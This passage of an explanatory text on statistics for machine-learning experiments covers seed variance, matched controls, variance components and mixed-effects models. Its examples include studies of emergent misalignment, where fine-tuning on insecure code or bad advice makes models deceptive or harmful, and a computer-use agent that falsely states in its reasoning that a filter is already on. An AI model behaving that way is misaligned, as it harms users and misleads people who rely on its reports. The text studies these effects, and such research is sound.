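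The Llama models' answers were also more harmful on average when sampled with some randomness than when the model always chose the most probable word. The ranges across seeds overlapped, though, so a researcher who fine-tuned only one model might have found the opposite. Repeated tests of the same model also gave different scores, which varied more after fine-tuning than before.

### Same prompts, different answers

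If a model behaves worse after fine-tuning on harmful data, the harmful content may not be the cause, since any fine-tuning might have done the same. A matched control, which is a second fine-tuning run with the same prompts and settings but different answers, helps separate the effect of the content from the effect of fine-tuning itself. For their control, Fraser and colleagues had Llama answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions and then fine-tuned it on its own answers, again with five seeds. Harmfulness was far lower than after training on the original answers, so most of the damage came from the content of those original answers.

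*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea on a larger scale. Its benchmark, EMERGE, compares eight open models before and after fine-tuning on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. Twelve of the datasets have a control with the same prompts and harmless answers. EMERGE measures eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on 3,202 test items, excluding items on the same subject as the training data. It also checks whether a model has simply become less capable. Misalignment barely changed after fine-tuning on the controls.

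Each model had one run per dataset, so each pair of harmful and control runs provides only one observation of the difference between them. Training randomness could have caused that difference, although the paper rules this out because both runs use the same seed. The shared seed gives both runs the same initial LoRA matrices, but they train on different answers, so their weights diverge from the first steps. Training can then amplify even tiny differences, as it did in Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers.

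Nearly all of the controls, 12 for each of eight models, left misalignment close to zero, so chance alone is unlikely to produce a large increase. Chance could still change the size of an increase caused by the harmful data, as the two seeds of DeepSeek-V3.1 suggest. The general finding that these datasets cause misalignment is therefore much more reliable than a ranking of the datasets or a detailed profile of one fine-tuned model. All the runs also used the same learning rate, which may have suited some datasets better than others.

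Control datasets can also cause misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues built two datasets from chemistry questions on a public forum, one with the most upvoted answer to each question and the other with the most downvoted. Both caused broad misalignment, although the downvoted answers caused more. Without the upvoted set, the whole effect would have seemed to come from bad answers.

Even when two datasets share the same prompts, their answers can differ in more ways than the researchers intend. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) ran into this in *An Emergent Mirage* while studying realignment, the recovery of a misaligned model through training on good examples. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice for the same questions, and then on the risky advice again. Misalignment dropped sharply after only 40 safe examples, and the second round of risky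 advice did not bring it back, so the model seemed to have become resistant.

They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, so the original comparison had changed both length and safety. When they gave each safe answer about the same length as its risky counterpart, most of the rapid realignment disappeared, and the realigned model could become misaligned again. The new result covers one base model and mainly one dataset, and shortening an answer can also remove warnings or change its tone. Still, it shows that a control needs the same checks as the main dataset, at least for length, format and the share of answers that contain code.

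### Subjects crossed with tasks

A dataset of bad medical advice has both a subject (medicine) and a task (giving advice). Most earlier studies changed only the subject, so they could not separate the effects of subject and task on how far misalignment spreads. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation). They wrote one set of prompts for each of the 12 combinations, with one aligned and one misaligned set of answers, which makes 24 datasets. They fine-tuned a separate model on each misaligned dataset and tested it on all 12 combinations.

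These are the average percentages of misaligned answers for two of the base models, by the task on which they were fine-tuned:

| Task in the training data | OLMo-3-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring | 62.7 | 69.4 |
| Advice | 52.3 | 59.6 |
| Critique | 46.7 | 56.7 |
| Summarisation | 24.2 | 22.7 |

The subject made little difference. For OLMo, the averages were 46.1 for medicine, 45.5 for sports and 47.9 for finance.

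Every combination had one run, always with seed 42. That is a weaker design than several seeds per combination, but not as weak as it sounds, because each task average covers three separately trained models and each subject average covers four. If single runs varied wildly, the subject averages would hardly lie within 2.4 points of each other. A lucky seed is therefore a poor explanation for a difference of 38 points between tutoring and summarisation, and the two base models rank the tasks in the same order. (The section on training corpus and learning rate explains the arithmetic of such designs.)

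The low figure for summarisation may be partly due to its training data, which was probably milder than that for the other tasks. To build the misaligned datasets, Askin and colleagues kept only answers with an alignment score below 30 out of 100. They raised the limit to 40 for summarisation because the stricter one yielded too few examples and missed summaries that left out important warnings. Even without summarisation, the OLMo averages range over 16 points between tasks, much more than between subjects.

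The study's main conclusion is that misalignment was usually strongest on test prompts that shared the task of the training data, while a change of subject mattered less. An artificial version of the experiment supports this. The researchers trained a small model from scratch on sequences from five invented "subjects" and six "tasks", each of which had two valid answer rules. They taught it to use the first rule everywhere, then fine-tuned it on the second rule in one combination of subject and task. Use of the second rule rose by 84 to 93 percentage points on the trained task in all five subjects, including one almost unrelated to the training subject. On the other tasks, the increase ranged from about zero to 78 points.

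This is good evidence for these subjects and tasks. But bad guidance in medicine, finance or sports can hurt the person who asks, so a grid that included poetry or pure mathematics might show a larger effect of subject. Fine-tuning on aligned versions of the same datasets restored alignment in most of the misaligned models, whichever combination of subject and task they had been trained on. Given the experience of Rao and colleagues, it would be worth repeating that test with answers of equal length.

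### Datasets as a sample

In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised a common mistake in experiments on language. For example, researchers would test many people on a few nouns and verbs, then draw conclusions about nouns and verbs in general. Their statistics allowed for differences between people but not for differences between words. Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. An effect is "fixed" if the study is only about the items it used, and "random" if those items are a sample from a larger population.

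The measured effect of insecure fine-tuning depends heavily on which test questions are used. In the GPT-4o replication by Schreiber and Goldstein, the secure copy outscored the insecure one by an average of 12.9 percentage points across the eight original questions, but by 32 points on one question and only 2 on another. If the eight questions are treated as a sample, the 95% interval for the average runs from about 3 to 23 points, however many answers the researchers collect for each question. Even that interval is optimistic, because the original team chose the questions for their interesting results. On the 48 questions fixed in advance, the difference was 6.5 points.

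Emergent misalignment may also look rare or almost universal depending on the training dataset. The claim that "narrow harmful data make models misaligned" covers many possible datasets, but a study of insecure code tests only one. Schreiber and Goldstein found that insecure code produced significant misalignment in 7 of 23 combinations of model and seed, while bad medical advice produced it in all 12 models. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that three new datasets gave small models a misalignment rate of 40%, compared with 6% before.

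Suppose a study uses D datasets with R runs each. Let σ_D be the standard deviation of the true effect between datasets and σ_R the standard deviation between runs on the same dataset. If evaluation error is small, the average effect has variance

σ_D²/D + σ_R²/(D × R)

More seeds reduce only the second term. With invented values of 10 points for σ_D and 3 points for σ_R, a budget of 12 runs gives:

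| Design | Standard error of the average effect (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 dataset, 12 seeds | 10.0 |
| 4 datasets, 3 seeds each | 5.1 |
| 12 datasets, 1 seed each | 3.0 |

A researcher with one dataset and 12 seeds would not notice the problem. They would estimate a standard error of only 0.9 points, because the spread between those runs contains no information about other datasets.

Running one seed on each of many datasets is an efficient way to estimate the average effect across datasets, because the spread of the results already includes the variation between runs. The single seed behind each of the 13 results in EMERGE is therefore less of a weakness for claims about the average dataset. The same design is poor for showing that dataset A is worse than dataset B, because the difference between two single runs may be due to chance. Testing whether one particular dataset is safe to use requires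 several runs on that dataset and none on the others. With matched controls, the observation for each dataset is the difference between the harmful run and its control. If all the differences have the same sign, a two-sided sign test reaches p < 0.05 with six datasets (2 × 0.5⁶ = 0.03) but not with five (0.06).

The formula assumes that the datasets are independent draws from the population of interest, but in studies of emergent misalignment they rarely are. Askin and colleagues generated all their datasets with the same language model and similar instructions. If that model has a characteristic way of writing bad advice, the 12 misaligned datasets share it and provide less evidence about human-written data than 12 datasets from different sources would. The forum answers collected by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues are useful because they come from a different source, although they cover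 only one field.

Selection bias is harder to correct. Domingues and colleagues chose their 13 datasets because they were known to cause emergent misalignment, which makes sense for studying the kinds of misalignment that result. But an average over those datasets would overestimate the risk from a typical narrow dataset. Estimating that risk would require datasets chosen without knowing their effects, such as a random sample of those companies use for fine-tuning.

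## Data batches crossed with seeds in a computer-use agent

The same data-collection procedure can produce many different datasets. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, measured how much this matters by collecting the training data for a recipe three times and training with the same eight seeds on each collection, or *data draw*.

Sahu and Pandey studied Holo3-35B-A3B, a computer-use agent, which is a model that operates websites. The model has 35 billion weights. It receives a screenshot and a list of its earlier actions and replies with the next action, such as a click at certain coordinates. They ran it on copies of well-known websites and found a different fault on each. On Fiverr, a marketplace for freelancers, it sometimes kept clicking after placing the right order. On Shopify, it left a required field empty. On Indeed, a job site, it never clicked the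 filter for remote jobs and wrongly stated in its reasoning that the filter was already on.

To repair these faults, Sahu and Pandey had a more capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose the right action for each screenshot. They then trained small LoRA matrices to produce those actions. For Shopify they used ordinary fine-tuning. For Fiverr and Indeed they added a reinforcement-learning term that makes harmful actions less likely, though on Fiverr ordinary fine-tuning alone repaired the fault completely and the reward term alone did nothing. The score is the share of new screenshots on which the trained model takes the corrective action. Claude also selected those screenshots, so the score measures how well the model learned Claude's judgement, not how often the agent finishes a task.

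### From a grid of scores to variance components

The design is *crossed*, which means that every seed meets every data draw. Such a grid lets researchers divide the total variance into variance components, one for each source. The usual model is

score = overall mean + effect of the data draw + effect of the seed + remainder

An invented grid with three draws and three seeds is enough to follow the arithmetic:

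| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Draw B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Draw C | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first step is to compute a mean square for each source:

- For the data draws, the squared distances of the row means from the overall mean add up to 0.18. Multiply by the three runs in each row and divide by the degrees of freedom (the number of draws minus one, here 2). The result is 0.27.
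- For the seeds, the column means are all equal, so the mean square is 0.
- The remainder of a run is its score minus its row mean, minus its column mean, plus the overall mean. In the first row the remainders are 0.2, 0 and −0.2. Over the whole grid their squares add up to 0.24, and with (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4 degrees of freedom the mean square is 0.06.

These mean squares still contain some noise. If all the draws were equally good, their averages would differ anyway, because each is an average of only three noisy runs. Purdue University's *Factorial Experiment with Random Effects*, a set of lecture slides, lists what each mean square should be on average. With a draws, b seeds and one run per cell:

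- data draws: σ²_remainder + b × σ²_data
- seeds: σ²_remainder + a × σ²_seed
- remainder: σ²_remainder

Solving for the variance components gives σ²_data = (0.27 − 0.06)/3 = 0.07, a standard deviation of 0.26. The estimate for the seeds is (0 − 0.06)/3 = −0.02. A variance can't be negative, so analysts usually replace such an estimate with zero.

These are the standard deviations that Sahu and Pandey obtained from 24 runs per task:

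| Task (mean score) | Data draw | Seed | Remainder | Choice of screenshots | Share of variance: data draw | Share of variance: seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiverr (0.79) | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 16% | 8% |
| Shopify (0.72) | 0.10 | 0.065 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 21% | 9% |
| Indeed (0.29) | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 48% | 10% |

Each share is one squared value divided by the sum of all four squares. For Indeed, the data draw's square is 0.26² = 0.0676 and the four squares add up to 0.140, so the data draw accounts for 48%.

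Sahu and Pandey conclude that the noise is never in the evaluation, because retesting the same checkpoint on the same screenshots gave the same result. As with *WinDOM*, this conclusion leaves out the choice of test items, which on Shopify accounts for 35% of the variance, as much as the remainder. Full attempts at a task were also less repeatable at first. While the server was still reloading the model before every attempt, two evaluations of the same configuration gave five successes out of five and then none out of five.

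### A seed number on different data

The small seed component does not rule out reseeding as the main source of variation, although Sahu and Pandey conclude that it does. In a crossed grid, the component measures whether a given seed number does better or worse than the others on average across the data draws. In the invented grid this average effect is exactly zero, yet changing the seed within any one draw moves the score by 0.2 or 0.4, and all of that movement is counted in the remainder.

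There is little reason to expect a seed to have the same effect on different data. It does give LoRA's matrix A the same initial values for every draw, and these might have a consistent effect, as initialisation number 12 seemed to have in the BERT grid of Dodge and colleagues. But the seed also sets the order of the examples, and a seed that puts example 7 first puts a different example first in each draw.

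If the seeds are unrelated across draws, it makes more sense to treat them as *nested*, with a separate set of eight inside each draw. Schielzeth and Nakagawa (2013) explain in *Nested by design* that a nested analysis pools the interaction with the nested factor, and that only a crossed design can separate the two. A researcher who has one dataset and wants to know how much the next run will differ needs the pooled variance. Adding the seed and remainder variances gives a standard deviation of √(0.12² + 0.22²) = 0.25 for Indeed, almost the same as the 0.26 for the data draw. It is 0.19 for Fiverr and 0.15 for Shopify, both larger than the 0.10 for the data draw.

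Sahu and Pandey call the remainder run-to-run nondeterminism, meaning variation that would persist with the same data and the same seed. Some of it may be nondeterminism. They mention one configuration that scored 0.05 and, after retraining, 0.86, though it is unclear whether the seed was the same. But as in the BERT grid, one run per cell is not enough to separate this noise from the interaction between seed and data. In a p × o grid with r runs per cell, the error term has p × o × (r − 1) degrees of freedom (SAS, *The VARCOMP Procedure*), which is zero when r is one. Retraining eight of the 24 cells with the same draw and seed would have been enough for a first estimate of the noise.

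Other experiments also suggest that interactions are large. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on sets of 1,000 labelled examples, with 1,000 runs for each source of randomness. To rate a source, they held everything else fixed, varied that source ten times and took the standard deviation of the scores. They repeated this with 100 settings of the other sources and averaged the results. This average includes the interaction, so the seed in the invented grid would get 0.2 instead of zero. They then subtracted the standard deviation due to all the other sources together and divided by the overall standard deviation. A result above zero means that the source affects the scores more than all the others combined.

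The choice of labelled examples averaged 0.34 and the division into training and test sets 0.52, which supports Sahu and Pandey's emphasis on data, though the second figure partly reflects chance in which items were used for testing. On tasks with two labels, however, the data order averaged 0.25 and the initial values 0.19. Two sources could not each outweigh everything else if their effects only added up, so much of the variation must come from combinations of sources. On tasks with more labels, the figure for data order was lower, at −0.14.

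*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation in loss of 0.0076 when only the initial values varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and additive, varying both would have given 0.0105. With five models per condition, the figures are too imprecise to prove much, but they agree with the much larger experiment by Summers and Dinneen.

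A seed's average effect can also be large. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) crossed three seeds with three levels of compression in a speech model. On its main measure, the performance gap between ethnic groups, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variance and compression for 8.3%. For the gender and age gaps, compression accounted for 87.5% and 90.8% of the variance. Such shares depend on the measure and the levels tested, so they are weak evidence about seeds in general.

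### Three draws and two degrees of freedom

The 48% figure for Indeed depends on the averages of three data draws, which leaves only two degrees of freedom. The published components imply a mean square of about 0.22² + 8 × 0.26² = 0.59 for the data draws. With the approximate method in the Purdue slides, this gives an interval of 0.13 to 2.2 for the standard deviation between draws. The upper limit is useless because a score between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5. In the slides' example, a component that also has two degrees of freedom has an interval of 0.002 to 270,781. The lecture notes *Mixed models intro.notes* recommend more than five levels of a factor, and preferably more than ten, for estimating a variance.

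The lower limit, 0.13, is more informative. Even at that value, the data draw would account for about a fifth of the variance on Indeed, so it almost certainly matters there. Sahu and Pandey's conclusion that its share grows with task difficulty is much less certain. The mean square for data draws is about five times as large on Indeed as on Fiverr, but with two degrees of freedom each, chance alone would produce a ratio that extreme about one time in three. The "at most 10%" figure for the seed is the largest of three estimates, not an upper limit. By the same method, the interval for the seed component on Indeed extends past 1.

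The measured variance also depends on how researchers draw the data. When Sahu and Pandey took several subsamples from a single batch instead of collecting new batches, the standard deviation of the Indeed scores fell from 0.36 to 0.18. None of the 24 runs on subsamples scored below 0.10, compared with three of the ten runs on independent draws. Subsamples of one batch share most of its peculiarities, including how many useful examples it contains, so they understate how much scores would vary between new batches.

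That explains only part of the drop. Removing the entire data component from 0.36 still leaves 0.25 from the seed and the remainder. The one batch was probably also easier than average to learn from reliably. If so, the remainder varies from draw to draw, whereas it is constant in the model behind the table.

### Five runs or 105 screenshots

Before building the grid, Sahu and Pandey had trained each repair with five seeds. On Indeed, the five models took the corrective action at rates of 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76 on the same 21 screenshots. The mean is 0.53, with a published 95% interval of 0.44 to 0.63.

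That interval comes from pooling all 5 × 21 = 105 results and resampling them as if they were independent. The usual formula for a proportion gives a standard error of √(0.53 × 0.47/105) = 0.049 and the same interval, 0.53 ± 1.96 × 0.049, or 0.44 to 0.63. None of the five models scored inside this interval.

For a claim about the recipe, the five runs are the observations. Their standard deviation is 0.39, so the standard error of the mean is 0.39/√5 = 0.174. A t-interval replaces 1.96 with 2.78, because it has to allow for estimating the standard deviation from only five values. It runs from 0.05 to 1.02, or in practice to 1. In this sense the 105 results are worth about as much as eight independent ones. The same calculation for the other tasks, including a repair on the recruitment site Mercor, gives:

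| Task | Mean of five runs | Interval from pooled screenshots | t-interval from five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiverr | 0.97 | 0.95 to 0.99 | 0.89 to 1 |
| Shopify | 0.71 | 0.58 to 0.84 | 0.35 to 1 |
| Indeed | 0.53 | 0.44 to 0.63 | 0.05 to 1 |
| Mercor | 0.14 | 0.08 to 0.19 | 0.08 to 0.20 |

Pooling did no harm on Mercor, where the five runs differed by no more than chance variation in the screenshots would explain, but checking this requires looking at the runs separately. The finding that each repair works still holds on Fiverr, Shopify and Mercor, where the untrained model never took the corrective action. On Indeed, the untrained model took it on 0.05 of the screenshots, which is right at the edge of the wider interval.

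*The MultiBERTs* had already introduced a bootstrap for this problem. A bootstrap draws new samples from the observed results, with repeats allowed, and uses the spread of their averages as the uncertainty. Its version resamples the seeds and the test items separately, so the uncertainty reflects both. For the five Indeed runs, resampling whole runs gives an interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.8. This is narrower than the t-interval because a bootstrap uses the spread of the observed runs as if it were the true spread, which tends to understate the uncertainty when there are only five runs.

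The comparison of finished tasks has the same weakness, because its significance test counts attempts rather than training runs. On a copy of LinkedIn, where the fault was sending an empty note, the repaired agent succeeded in 8 of 20 attempts and the original in none of 15 (p = 0.006).

### Results with two peaks

The five Indeed scores fall into two groups, three near 0.8 and two at 0.24 or below, with none near the mean of 0.53. With ten runs, Sahu and Pandey estimate one peak at 0.09, containing 40% of the runs, and another at 0.80, containing the rest. Somebody who trains the model once should therefore expect either a good repair or almost none, rather than a score near 0.5. Sahu and Pandey prefer the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores, but it is 0.56, which also falls between the two groups.

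They support the two peaks with the dip test, which Hartigan and Hartigan (1985) proposed in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*. The test starts from the curve that shows, for each score, the share of runs that scored that much or less. The dip is the largest vertical distance between this curve and the closest such curve for a distribution with one peak. The p-value comes from comparing the dip with the dips of random samples from a uniform distribution, which is used because it is flat, and so its samples are the most easily mistaken for two-peaked ones among single-peaked distributions.

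The dip test gives p = 0.07 for the ten runs. Sahu and Pandey write that it rejects a single peak, but at the usual 5% threshold it does not. *diptest issues*, a guide to the standard software, treats p = 0.087 in one example as not enough evidence against a single peak. The other statistical support is a comparison of fitted models, in which two groups did much better than one even after a penalty for the extra parameters. This comparison is fragile with ten points, because a narrow group placed around a few neighbouring scores can greatly improve the fit. *Good things peak in pairs*, a note on measures of bimodality, warns that no single statistic is fully reliable and advises looking at the distribution as well.

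The scores still seem likely to have two peaks here. In a further check, seven of 23 runs failed badly while others reached 0.94. The untrained model produced the right click in only 1.4% of random samples, so training has to build up an action that the model almost never takes. This may succeed in some runs and never start in others, which could explain the two peaks. Sahu and Pandey add that neither the LoRA rank nor the number of examples controls which runs succeed. Their evidence for this is weak, since the ranks they list had two runs each, with scores such as 0.57 and 0.00 for rank 8 and 0.62 and 0.10 for rank 64.

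The failure rate is also uncertain, because three failures in ten runs are compatible with any rate from 7% to 65%. If the true rate is 30%, there is a 34% chance that a study with three seeds will have no failures, and a 17% chance with five seeds.

Sahu and Pandey had earlier made the opposite mistake. In a previous draft, they reported 0 successes out of 14 on Indeed over four attempts at fine-tuning, and concluded that training could not fix this fault. They withdrew the claim after the five-seed experiment and now regard the failures as unlucky draws. Bad luck could easily explain one failure, but if each attempt had a 30% chance of failing, four independent attempts would all fail less than 1% of the time. Some of the earlier methods may therefore have been worse, or the attempts may have shared a poor batch of data.

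They also withdrew the claim that more examples steadily improve a repair. With one seed, the score rose from 0.47 with four examples to 0.82 with 16. When they repeated the experiment with three data seeds at each size, the averages were 0.44, 0.25 and 0.40, with no upward trend.

### Forty-six runs per task

Sahu and Pandey treat the two repairs as equally difficult, although the means are 0.71 for Shopify and 0.53 for Indeed, because they calculate that establishing a difference of 0.18 would take about 46 runs per task. The sample-size formula used for the Greek model gives the same number. For 80% power the constant 1.28 becomes 0.84, and averaging the two variances gives a σ of 0.308, so n = 2 × (2.80 × 0.308/0.18)² = 46. But they calculate their standard deviations using the number of runs as the divisor, rather than that number minus one. With five runs this makes the standard deviations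 11% too small, and correcting them raises the requirement to 58 runs per task.

They apply the same reasoning to published work on computer-use agents, which often reports a single run per method. One paper in the field reports a gain of 7.7 percentage points. If a new method were truly better by that much, and scores varied as much as these, the new method would score lower in 33% to 44% of single-run comparisons.

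More seeds would not settle the comparison between Shopify and Indeed. The mean for Indeed was 0.53 in the five-seed experiment and 0.29 in the grid, and Sahu and Pandey attribute this difference to different data draws. The gap between the two tasks was 0.18 in the five-seed experiment and 0.43 in the grid. The grid estimate has a standard error of about 0.18, which comes mostly from having three data draws per task.

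If the published components for Indeed are roughly right, the 3 × 8 grid estimates the average score with a standard error of 0.16. As with the invented datasets in the previous section, giving each of the 24 runs its own independently drawn batch and seed would lower the standard error, here to 0.07. But that design could not separate the effect of the data from that of the seed, and it would require collecting 24 batches instead of three.

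## A summarisation result reanalysed with a mixed-effects model

Mean squares suit a balanced grid, in which every data draw is paired with every seed. A mixed-effects model can also estimate variance components from less regular experiments and compare recipes at the same time. Hagmann and colleagues demonstrated this on R3F, a fine-tuning method from 2020 that had the best published results on two summarisation datasets at the time. R3F matters little today, but the analysis is still worth learning from. Its main comparison, however, left out the variation between runs.

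### The best run and the average run

Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, proposed R3F as a way to make fine-tuning more stable. The network processes each training example twice, once normally and once with a little random noise added to the numbers that represent the text. Training then penalises any difference between the two outputs:

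loss = ordinary loss + λ × difference between the outputs

The constant λ sets the regularisation strength, and the noise can follow a normal or a uniform distribution. For summarisation, the paper listed three values of λ (0.001, 0.01 and 0.1) and both noise distributions as the settings to search. The base model was BART, an early pretrained language model, and the main dataset was CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles with short summaries. ROUGE-1 scores a generated summary from 0 to 100 by the words it shares with a reference summary. Plain BART had a published ROUGE-1 score of 44.16, and R3F reached 44.38.

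Hagmann and colleagues trained plain BART with 18 seeds. For R3F they combined the three strengths, the two noise types and five seeds, which gave 30 runs. The two ways of comparing the recipes gave opposite results:

| Comparison | Plain BART | R3F | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best run against best run | 44.15 | 44.72 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| All 18 runs against all 30 | 44.15 | 41.06 | below 0.0001 |

The first p-value comes from lecture slides by Riezler and Hagmann. Plain BART has the same score in both rows because its seeds hardly mattered (a standard deviation below 0.2 points). ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of words, and ROUGE-L, which uses the longest shared sequence, show the same reversal. (The printed ROUGE-2 scores of the best runs, 21.13 and 21.17, are almost equal, but the reported effect size implies a gap about ten times as large, so one of them is probably a misprint.)

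### Fixed effects, random effects and nested models

Both p-values come from a model of the score that each run gets on each article:

score of run j on article i = β₀ + β₁ × R3Fⱼ + aᵢ + eᵢⱼ

R3Fⱼ is 1 for an R3F run and 0 for a plain one, so β₀ is plain BART's average and β₁ is the difference between the recipes. These are fixed effects, which the model estimates as separate numbers. The term aᵢ describes how much easier or harder article i is than the average. It is a random effect, so the model assumes that the aᵢ come from a normal distribution and estimates its variance. The remainder is eᵢⱼ. A model with both fixed and random effects is called mixed.

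Whether an effect should be fixed or random depends on the claim, as with Clark's nouns and verbs. Recipes are normally fixed and seeds random, because researchers want conclusions that apply beyond the particular seeds they ran. Regularisation strength could be either, depending on whether the claim concerns these three values or any that other people might choose. Random effects can also be more practical. *DEPART* (2026) analyses seven language models on about 18 benchmarks in 54 languages, which produces hundreds of pairwise combinations. Estimates would be unstable if each combination had a separate fixed effect, while a random effect pulls estimates based on little data towards the average.

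The article effect makes the comparison more precise because both recipes summarise the same articles. ROUGE-1 varies between articles with a standard deviation of 9.6 points, and comparing two runs article by article cancels this variation. For the two best runs, this comparison reduces the standard error of the difference from about 0.15 to 0.07 points. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reports a smaller gain for six published models on 1,497 questions, where adding a question effect reduced the standard error of a difference from 1.57 to 1.30 percentage points.

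To test β₁, one fits the model twice, once as above and once with β₁ fixed at zero. The second model is nested in the first, because it is a special case of it. The likelihood, ℓ, measures how probable a fitted model makes the observed scores. The larger model always fits at least as well, so the test asks whether it fits better than chance would explain:

W = 2 × (log ℓ₁ − log ℓ₀)

If the recipes are equally good and the sample is large, W approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom because one model has one extra parameter. W would then exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. For the two best runs, W is about 59.

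Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) gives less biased variance estimates than ordinary maximum likelihood, but REML likelihoods can't be used to compare models with different fixed effects. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) therefore estimates its effects with REML and refits the models with ordinary maximum likelihood for the tests that compare them.

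A mixed-effects model can also show which articles a difference comes from. Hagmann and colleagues added each article's reading ease and word rarity to the model, and let the gap between the two best runs depend on them. R3F's advantage on ROUGE-2 came mostly from easy articles with common words, which make up less than a quarter of the data.

### Variance components and the reliability coefficient

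For the 30 R3F runs, Hagmann and colleagues also fitted a model with random effects for article, strength, noise type and seed. These are the ROUGE-1 components, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the rounding corrected from the slides. The last two columns are calculated from them:

| Source | Variance | Share | SD (points) | Share for a run's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article | 0.00923 | 55.7% | 9.6 | – |
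| Regularisation strength | 0.00254 | 15.3% | 5.0 | 94% |
| Seed | 0.00012 | 0.7% | 1.1 | 4.5% |
| Noise type | 0.00005 | 0.3% | 0.7 | 1.7% |
| Remainder | 0.00464 | 28.0% | 6.8 | under 0.1% |

The published shares divide up the variance of a single article's score, but people usually compare runs by their average score over all 11,490 test articles. Every run uses the same articles, so their difficulty does not make the averages differ, and averaging reduces the remainder from 6.8 points to about 0.06. Strength then accounts for nearly all the variance in these averages, instead of 15%.

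The seed's standard deviation of 1.1 points is about twice the 0.57-point advantage of the best R3F run, although Hagmann and colleagues call the seed's contribution negligible. This variation may come largely from the runs with λ = 0.1, which did badly. The figure also covers only a seed number's average effect over the six settings, so any interaction between seed and settings goes into the remainder, as in the grid for the computer-use agent.

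The reliability coefficient is the variance between the measured objects divided by the total variance. Here the objects are articles:

φ = 0.00923 / 0.01658 = 0.56

Hagmann and colleagues follow the convention that a value below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 is good, and anything higher is excellent. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 (0.63) are therefore moderate and ROUGE-L (0.48) is poor.

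These labels are easy to misread. *Measured or Real?* (2026) defines a measurement by its units, such as test items, and its replicates, such as training seeds. Here the units are articles, so φ describes how consistently the scores separate easy articles from hard ones when the training configuration changes. If the variance between articles were twice as large, φ would rise to 0.72, even though training would be no more stable. For a claim about a recipe's average score, the standard deviations in points are more informative.

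### The missing run effect

A run with a bad setting produces worse summaries of nearly every article, so its 11,490 remainders eᵢⱼ share a common part. The model treats them as independent, a mistake that *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) calls pseudoreplication. Grouping the scores by article therefore does not allow the test to account for "arbitrary kinds of uncertainty" from training, although Hagmann and colleagues write that it does.

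The repair is one more random effect, rⱼ, for the run:

score of run j on article i = β₀ + β₁ × R3Fⱼ + aᵢ + rⱼ + eᵢⱼ

In the R package lme4, this is `score ~ recipe + (1 | article) + (1 | run)`. With R runs and m articles, the uncertainty that training adds to a recipe's average has variance

σ²_run/R + σ²_remainder/(R × m)

Adding more articles reduces only the second term. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a reinforcement-learning study, uses a fuller version of this formula for agents tested on the same maps. It includes a separate term for maps that suit some seeds better than others.

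The published components allow a rough reconstruction of what the run effect would do to the second comparison, in which R3F trails by 3.09 points:

| Analysis | Standard error (points) | Degrees of freedom | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article effect only, as published | 0.02 | hundreds of thousands | effectively 0 |
| Run effect added | 1.0 | 46 | 0.004 |
| Six settings fixed, seeds random | at least 0.5 | 4 | at least 0.003 |
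| Strengths, noise types and seeds random | 3.0 | about 2 | 0.4 |

The difference is about 138 standard errors from zero in the published analysis, but three when the model includes a run effect. The second analysis still treats the 30 R3F runs as independent, although ten of them share each regularisation strength. The third row is better for a claim about these six settings, and it supports the conclusion that R3F did worse on average over them. It says "at least" because the variance components leave out interactions. The fourth row applies to a claim about regularisation strengths in general, of which the experiment sampled three.

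*Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) reports a similar problem. It uses many brain recordings to compare three languages, but states that the comparison has only about one degree of freedom, so ordinary mixed-model p-values overstate confidence.

The article-only model is correct for a claim about finished models, such as the six that Mandujano Reyes compares. The p-value of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ is therefore good evidence that one particular R3F checkpoint beats one particular BART checkpoint on articles of this kind. With one run per recipe, no statistical model can separate the run effect from the recipe effect, so the claim can't be extended to the recipes.

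*Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) pretrained small language models on one language and then on English, to see whether evidence about grammar in the first language carried over. The study had 24 conditions with three seeds each, or 72 runs. The mixed-effects model for the main test included random effects for both run and test item. The first-language evidence raised accuracy on that test by 1.7 percentage points on average, and the interval for the effect excluded zero by a wide margin. When the two languages shared no vocabulary, the interval included zero. Three runs provide little information about any one condition, but the mixed-effects model estimates a single run variance from all 24 conditions.

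Studies that test several checkpoints from one run also need a run effect. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), another pretraining study, treats such checkpoints as repeated measurements and either gives each run its own random effect or clusters standard errors by run.

### Degrees of freedom with a few runs

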